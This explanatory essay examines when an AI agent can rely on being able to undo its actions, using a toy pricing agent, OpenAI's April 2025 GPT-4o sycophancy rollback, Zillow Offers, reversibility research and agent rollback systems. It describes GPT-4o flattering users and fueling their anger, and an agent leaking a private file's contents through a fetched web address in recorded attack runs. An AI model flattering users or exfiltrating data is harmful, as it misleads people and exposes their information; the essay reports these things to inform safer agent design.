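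Losing money can also prevent a recovery. A shop that has run out of cash can restore its old prices, but it can't buy stock to sell.

### An undo is another correction

The agent uses the same late and noisy figures to decide whether to undo an action as it does for every other decision. Suppose a new ad brings in five more sales a day than the old one, but a few unlucky days make it look worse, and the agent switches back. The shop loses those five sales every day from then on. The agent can't discover the mistake from later sales figures because the better ad is no longer running, and regression to the mean may even make the reversal seem to have worked.

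Even a correct reversal can cause trouble. Because of the lag, an agent still sees poor sales for seven mornings after it restores the old price. If it doesn't allow for this delay, it may keep correcting, and it could undo seven good changes before it sees the first result of the one reversal it needed.

### Small reversible steps that add up

Suppose the agent raises prices by 1% every week, and each increase lowers average daily sales by 0.5. The agent would need more than two years of daily counts for a drop that small to reach twice its standard error, so each increase looks harmless. After 20 weeks, prices are 22% higher and the shop is making ten fewer sales a day.

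The agent would eventually notice a loss that large. But if it reverses only the latest increase, it gets back at most half a sale a day. Even if it reverses all 20, customers may have found another shop by then. Checking whether the agent can reverse each step doesn't show whether it can reverse the combined effect.

Steps that are harmless on their own can also become irreversible in combination. Reading a private file changes nothing, and neither, usually, does fetching a web page. But an agent that has read the file can put its contents into the address of the page it requests, and it can't take back what it has sent.

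Waghmare and Sufi built a "session guard" that, once an agent has read data, treats any action that could send data outside as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs by a 2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The guard would have paused all 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action, while a rule that only separated reading from writing would have paused 18. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard needed 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule.

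All 11 extra catches came from treating web visits as possible leaks. The replay also doesn't show what the agents or their users would have done after a pause.

### GPT-4o's rollback in April 2025

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, shows both the value and the limits of a rollback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

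OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the faulty model for about four days.

OpenAI had tested the update before release, but it had no specific test for sycophancy. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive figures and launched it.

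OpenAI had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. Ratings are an early indicator, and people can like an agreeable answer that does them no good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

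The rollback worked, and without it the model would have kept behaving this way until OpenAI trained a replacement. But the rollback couldn't take back advice that people had already received or acted on. OpenAI didn't estimate how much harm the update did, so nobody can calculate the update's exposure.

The fault was also fairly easy to notice because so many people were using the model and could complain. A smaller change in the same direction might have stayed in place for months.

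### Zillow's home-buying program

Zillow, an American property website, faced a much longer lag with Zillow Offers, its program for buying, renovating and reselling homes. Chief executive Rich Barton said the program depended on forecasting home prices accurately three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021).

Zillow could in principle reverse any purchase by selling the home. But it couldn't be sure whether it had paid too much until the home sold, and by then it had bought many more. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

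Zillow Group (2021) announced on November 2 that it would close its home-buying program and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the book value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. It had already signed contracts to buy those homes, so its stock of homes would keep growing for a while after it decided to stop.

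On Zillow Group's earnings call, managers explained how the losses had built up. Zillow had planned to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on each home, but it made 5.8% in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. Chief financial officer Allen Parker said that the company had decided to buy faster after a good first quarter. Its forecasts were at first too low because prices were rising rapidly, and then price growth slowed sharply. Zillow had therefore bought more homes in response to results from a fast-rising market, but would be selling them after growth had slowed.

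In February 2022, The Real Deal (2022) reported that Zillow had sold its homes faster and at smaller losses than it had predicted, but had lost about $25,000 per home on average before interest. Zillow Group (2022) still didn't expect to finish closing the program until the second half of that year. The division that ran it lost $881 million before tax in 2021. That figure includes ordinary running costs, and the division had also lost $320 million the year before, so mispriced homes don't account for all of it.

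People made the main decisions in both cases. OpenAI's staff reviewed the update before launching it, and Zillow's managers chose to buy faster. Requiring human approval would therefore not have been enough to prevent either mistake.

### Measuring reversibility

Reinforcement-learning researchers have tried to give agents a number for how reversible an action is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state to another:

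R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve

Here N is the number of steps from state x to state y, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If the agent can be sure of getting back in one step and γ is 0.99, then R is 0.99. If it can never get back, R is 0.

A simple penalty would be 1 − R, where x is the present state and y is the state the agent should be able to return to. But an agent that has broken one vase would then get the largest possible penalty and could break a hundred more for free. Relative reachability instead measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state s, and takes the average over all of them:

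penalty = average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(present; s), 0)

The baseline is the state the agent would have reached by doing nothing instead of taking its last action. Comparing the actual state with this baseline can miss a delayed effect. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact after that step. By the time it falls off and breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the baseline contains a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both states forward, assuming the agent does nothing more, and compare the two futures.

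The measure can thus include delayed harm, but it doesn't account for late discovery. N counts the steps on the best route back, as if the agent knew about the mistake and started reversing it at once. In the shop, a price that the agent can restore in one day gets a simple penalty of 0.01, whether the agent discovers the mistake tomorrow or in a month. If N counted all 31 days until the agent reversed a 10% fall, the penalty would be 0.27.

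#### Learning which actions an agent can reverse

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) defines an action's reversibility as the highest probability of returning to the earlier state within K steps. Calculating this exactly requires a model of the environment, so the researchers approximate it by training a neural network to predict which of two events from past experience came first, with each pair shown in random order.

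Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, uses a falling glass and a rubber ball to explain how a network can estimate reversibility by predicting which of two events came first. The glass is always on the table before it lies shattered on the floor, so the network can predict the order with high confidence. The ball bounces back up, so the network can only guess. The method treats a change as irreversible when the network's confidence in the order is very high. The agent can then either receive a penalty for such actions or avoid them.

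The researchers tested the penalty on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes and can get them permanently stuck. Only about 1% of actions were irreversible, and reversing one push took 17 further actions. With the penalty, an agent got stuck less often but could still make irreversible moves when it had to. Ferret estimates that about half of the levels require such moves.

This method doesn't account for late discovery either. The shop's price records contain both increases and decreases, so the network can't predict from two prices which came first. It would rate a price change as reversible however many sales the shop lost before the agent reversed it. The network would need records of lost customers to learn that some effects of a price increase last.

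*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the method for comparing only events within a fixed period, which favors short-term judgments. It replaces the neural network with a running estimate of reversibility from the agent's own experience, and adds a way to roll back. Such an estimate could be low partly because the agent discovers its mistakes late. If the shop's agent usually takes 31 days to reverse a bad price, and K, the period within which a reversal counts, is seven days, the estimate leaves those reversals out.

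#### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that putting off an irreversible action has extra value when better information is on its way, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. This extra value is called quasi-option value.

Suppose the shop could close its counter and sell only online. The landlord would immediately rent the space to someone else, so the shop couldn't reopen the counter. Closing now would save $1,000 this quarter. Over the following year, closing would be equally likely to gain the shop $10,000 or cost it $10,000, and the shop will learn which by the end of the quarter.

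| Choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Never close | $0 |
| Close now, permanently | $1,000 + ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $10,000 = $1,000 |
| Wait, and close only if the news is good | ½ × $10,000 = $5,000 |

Closing now looks better than never closing, but waiting is better still. Without the news, waiting would be worth nothing, so its quasi-option value is $5,000.

If the shop could reopen the counter at no cost, it should close it now. It would save the $1,000 and reopen if the news was bad, for an expected gain of $6,000. This is Bezos's argument, but it works only if the news comes in time. If the shop learned the answer only at the end of the following year, it would lose the full $10,000 in the bad case, and the reversible closure would be worth $1,000, the same as the permanent one.

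The calculation can therefore account for late discovery if the analyst enters the date when the information will arrive. In the simplest version, the information arrives before the next decision, whatever the shop does in the meantime. But an agent that acts daily often learns about an action only by trying it, so waiting may provide no information, which is a good reason to start with a small trial.

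### Undo systems for language-model agents

Several recent systems let language-model agents undo their actions, but such systems are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Those 27 include systems that only correct an agent's memory or recover from a half-finished task, so even fewer can reverse something outside the agent, such as a payment.

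Most of the systems for undoing an agent's actions record what the agent does and look for an action that compensates for it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier examples. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions and reverses a group of them depending on a measure of severity. Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a way to undo the action.

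*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs every tool call and starts a recovery when the software or a user-written check reports an error. If it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This could be dangerous, because a tool with no known undo may have permanent effects.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback itself, for instance when it keeps repeating steps without progress or one of its assumptions looks doubtful. It returns to an earlier state but keeps a lesson about what went wrong, to avoid making the same mistake again.

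These triggers suit mistakes that show up while the agent is working. If the shop's agent sets a price 10% too high, the website accepts it without an error. Recovery doesn't start until someone connects the price with sales over the following weeks, and by then the agent has finished that task and begun many others.

A system may be safer if it shows users what it can't undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which warns of an "illusion of complete reversibility", describes a rollback screen that shows the user in advance which steps the program can restore and which it can't. The shop's agent could give the owner a similar list, marking the old price as restorable and the money already spent as unrecoverable.

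Anyone who relies on an undo also has to test it. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web form, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored the unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't, and none of the three restored text in a rich-text editor. Whether closing the tab could be undone depended on the browser and the type of text field, which an agent might not know.

### How reversal can limit harm

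Being able to undo a change is still useful. If the shop's agent never reversed a change that loses the shop five sales a day, the shop would lose 1,825 sales in a year instead of 154. OpenAI's rollback ended a problem within days. Undoing helps more if the agent also limits how much harm a change can do before anyone notices.

A staged release, in which the agent makes a change for a few customers before extending it to everyone, reduces the loss before a harmful change is reversed. Suppose the shop tries each change on a tenth of its customers, knows how much that group normally buys, and tunes a CUSUM chart to the size of the fall in sales it wants to detect. The shop then loses about 35 sales on average before reversing the change, whether the fall is 10%, 20% or 30%, compared with 110 to 158 if the change applied to everyone.

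A smaller group gives less information each day, so detection takes about five times as long and the loss falls by less than a factor of ten. Detecting a 20% fall takes about 27 days instead of 5. With the seven-day lag added, the agent would need to hold the change at the first stage for about five weeks on average to catch the problem. If it waited only three days, it wouldn't have a complete record for even one day.

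Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* recommends gradually releasing changes to the agents themselves. It advises against letting agents modify their own behavior while they run, because noisy feedback can make them worse and a bad automatic update can affect every copy at once. It also recommends testing changes offline before release and monitoring the feedback system, since a fault there could stop results from arriving without anyone noticing.

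A staged release catches only the faults that someone measures. OpenAI had tried its update on a small group, but was checking whether users liked the model. It has since added a test for sycophancy to its release process, and plans to let volunteers try some models before launch and give feedback.

The agent can also give each change an expiry date. If a new price ends automatically after 14 days, a 10% fall in sales can lose at most 70 sales, even if the agent never detects it. Good changes would expire too, and 14 days may not be enough to prove they are good. The limit disappears if the agent renews every change by default.

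If the agent makes one change at a time, it has a clean earlier state to return to and can more easily identify the cause of a fall. But if it waits 31 days after each change, it can make only about 12 a year. Holdout groups let it test several changes at once, as long as it assigns customers to each test independently and the changes don't affect one another much. Either way, the agent gives up much of the speed that made reversible decisions attractive.

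### When the claim holds

An agent can reasonably act without approval on the grounds that it can undo the action if all of the following are true:

- Someone has tested the undo, and it removes the mistake without erasing later work.
- The agent watches a measure that would reveal the fault, and changes few enough things at once to trace the fault to its cause.
- The owner can afford the exposure, calculated with the full feedback lag and a realistic detection delay, together with any losses that continue after the reversal.
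- The same is true of all the agent's recent changes taken together, including those whose results haven't arrived yet.

The shop's agent could meet these conditions by showing a new headline to a tenth of the audience for five weeks. Raising prices for every customer in the week before Christmas wouldn't meet them, because the complete results would arrive after most of the season's customers had bought their presents elsewhere.
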